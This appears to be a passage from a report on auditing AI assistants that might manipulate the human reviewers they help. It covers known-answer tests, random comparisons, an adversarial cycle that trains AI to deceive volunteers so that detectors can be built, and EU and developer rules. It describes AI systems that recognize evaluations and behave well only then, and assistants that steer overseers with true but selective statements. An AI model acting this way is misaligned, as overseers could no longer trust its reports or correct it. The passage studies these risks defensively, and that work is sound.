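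A shift in the approval rate doesn't prove that the assistant is steering the overseer, either, since even-handed help can also cause one. The comparison on ordinary cases shows that her verdicts have changed, and the known-answer cases help show whether the change was warranted.

### Objections to the protocol

Cases with known answers are scarcest where the work is hardest to oversee. A company can plant a defect in a billing program, but nobody can plant a subtle flaw in work that no one at the company understands. Planted defects may also be easier to find than real ones. Old cases help somewhat, because defects often come to light months later, but those are probably the more obvious defects. When a rater has to choose between a gentle answer and a blunt one, there may be no right choice.

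This objection doesn't apply to the random comparison, which doesn't need right answers. It would show that raters with an assistant prefer gentle answers more often than raters without one. Measurement can't settle whether that is acceptable, so the employer would have to decide it as a matter of policy. The comparison would give overseers less information than they need, but considerably more than most would otherwise have.

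Recording a verdict first could also anchor the overseer to her own mistake. Yan names this risk, and the experiment did not rule it out. When the advice was right, people who had answered first had 18% lower odds of giving a right answer. The difference could be due to chance, but the true reduction could also be as large as 40%. An employer whose assistant is very accurate might lose more from first verdicts than it gains. It could test this by having reviewers skip the first verdict on a random share of cases, which would add a third arm to the audit.

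The assistant may recognize a test and behave well only then. Franklin and colleagues mention AI systems that learned to identify evaluations and stopped their unwanted behavior until the evaluation was over. The late snapshot of o3 that kept its promises when it expected a grader to reward honesty suggests how an overseer's assistant could do the same. Tests that use planted defects are especially vulnerable, since the defects may share a style that the assistant can recognize.

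Employers can make it harder for the assistant to recognize the known-answer cases by choosing them afterward. If a defect surfaces in March in a change that the reviewer approved in January, the employer can check the log to see what the assistant told her. The assistant couldn't have recognized this case as a test in January, because nobody yet knew it would become one. The random comparison has the same advantage, since it uses ordinary work. But the program that withholds help must not reveal the pattern to the assistant. The answers also arrive too late to prevent the first mistakes.

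Finally, the protocol needs an auditor with full access to the system. Salvi and colleagues point out that conversational systems are difficult to audit without seeing their objectives, constraints and logs. Makers may resist giving that access, and the logs contain the reviewer's error record, which her employer has good reason to keep from any system she checks.

### Using AI to find people's weak points

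A more ambitious proposal from AI safety research is to have AI systems look for ways to manipulate people, so that people can learn to resist them. It resembles the way security teams attack their own software to find the holes. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. A developer trains one AI system to persuade volunteers of both true and false claims.
2. A second system studies the successful deceptions and describes each technique in terms that people can recognize.
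3. A third system learns to flag these techniques, and people check a random sample of its flags.
4. The first system trains against the third, which pushes it to find new techniques, and the cycle repeats.

Overseers would learn about the most dangerous techniques, and the detector would monitor the assistants they use. The developer would never deploy the system it had trained to deceive. If the cycle kept pace with each new generation of models, the defenders would see a technique before a deployed assistant could use it on them.

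The proposal distinguishes techniques that work equally well for true and false claims, such as an appeal to urgency, from those that work better for true ones, such as a test that the overseer can run herself. Training on this distinction could help people tell true claims from false ones, whereas a list of tricks might only make them suspicious, as some of the false-news games did.

An overseer would still need to interpret a flag carefully, because its meaning depends on how often the AI is deceptive. Suppose a certain kind of argument is three times as common when an AI is deceiving someone as when it is honest. If half of all the AI's arguments were deceptive, a flagged argument would have a 75% chance of being deceptive. If only 5% were, the chance would be about 14%, and an overseer who rejected every flagged recommendation would mostly be rejecting honest ones.

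Checking a random sample of conversations can also miss manipulation. If an assistant manipulates people in 1% of conversations, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one case. If it does so in only 0.1%, the chance is below 10%, even if those conversations involve the most important decisions.

The important techniques may also lack recognizable signs. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the model that used more manipulative cues was not consistently more persuasive, and an assistant that misleads people with true statements may use no suspicious wording. The most obvious danger is that the research would produce a manual for manipulating people. Advertisers and fraudsters could use it immediately, while the defenses would take time to reach everyone else. A developer could limit the damage by recording how easily people were deceived and destroying the details of the techniques,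 but would then have nothing to train the detector on.

### Laws and developers' rules

Two articles of the EU's AI Act bear directly on overseers, and three AI developers have published relevant rules for their own models.

| | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 5** | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Applies since February 2, 2025 |
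| **AI Act, Article 14** | Human oversight of high-risk systems, by people who can stay aware of automation bias | Applies from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| **Anthropic's constitution for Claude** | No exploiting of psychological weaknesses, and no false impressions created by true statements or selective emphasis | Published January 2026 and used in training |
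| **OpenAI's Model Spec** | No steering of users toward the model's own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts | OpenAI's public guidelines for its models |
| **Microsoft's draft code of conduct** | Human control ranks above capability, autonomy and finishing a task | Draft of September 2026, with a revision meant to guide development from 2027 |

Article 5 covers harm to third parties as well as to the person being influenced. The ban could therefore apply to an assistant that manipulated a reviewer into an approval that seriously harmed customers, but probably not if the result was a few wrong refund balances. Before the law was adopted, Franklin and colleagues recommended a broad definition of subliminal techniques, covering any influence whose existence, workings or effects the person is unlikely to notice. A one-way reminder would fit that definition, since the reviewer sees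 the message but doesn't know how it works. The ban would still require significant harm.

Article 14 was due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed it. It is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name, but it requires only awareness of it, and the experiments on warnings suggest that an overseer can be aware of a bias and still be subject to it. Vicente and Matute add that current legislation doesn't define adequate human supervision. An employer could presumably comply by training its staff and documenting the training, without measuring whether they catch errors. Ordinary code review for a billing service probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it.

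On paper, Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules go further than the law. Both cover omission and selective emphasis, so they would forbid a model to give a misleading account of the refund change, even if every statement was true and no one suffered serious harm. Microsoft's draft focuses on keeping people in charge, for example by requiring models to accept being shut down. That protects an overseer's power to refuse, but this power would be of little use if an assistant had already persuaded her to agree.

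All three developers' documents govern how a model behaves, but a model is only part of an assistant. A single line of ordinary software could control when the one-way reminder appears by comparing two verdicts. The model would have written an accurate, polite reminder about tidy code without breaking any of its developer's rules. To prevent this, an employer would have to include the triggers, the logs and the right to withhold help at random in its contract with the assistant's supplier.
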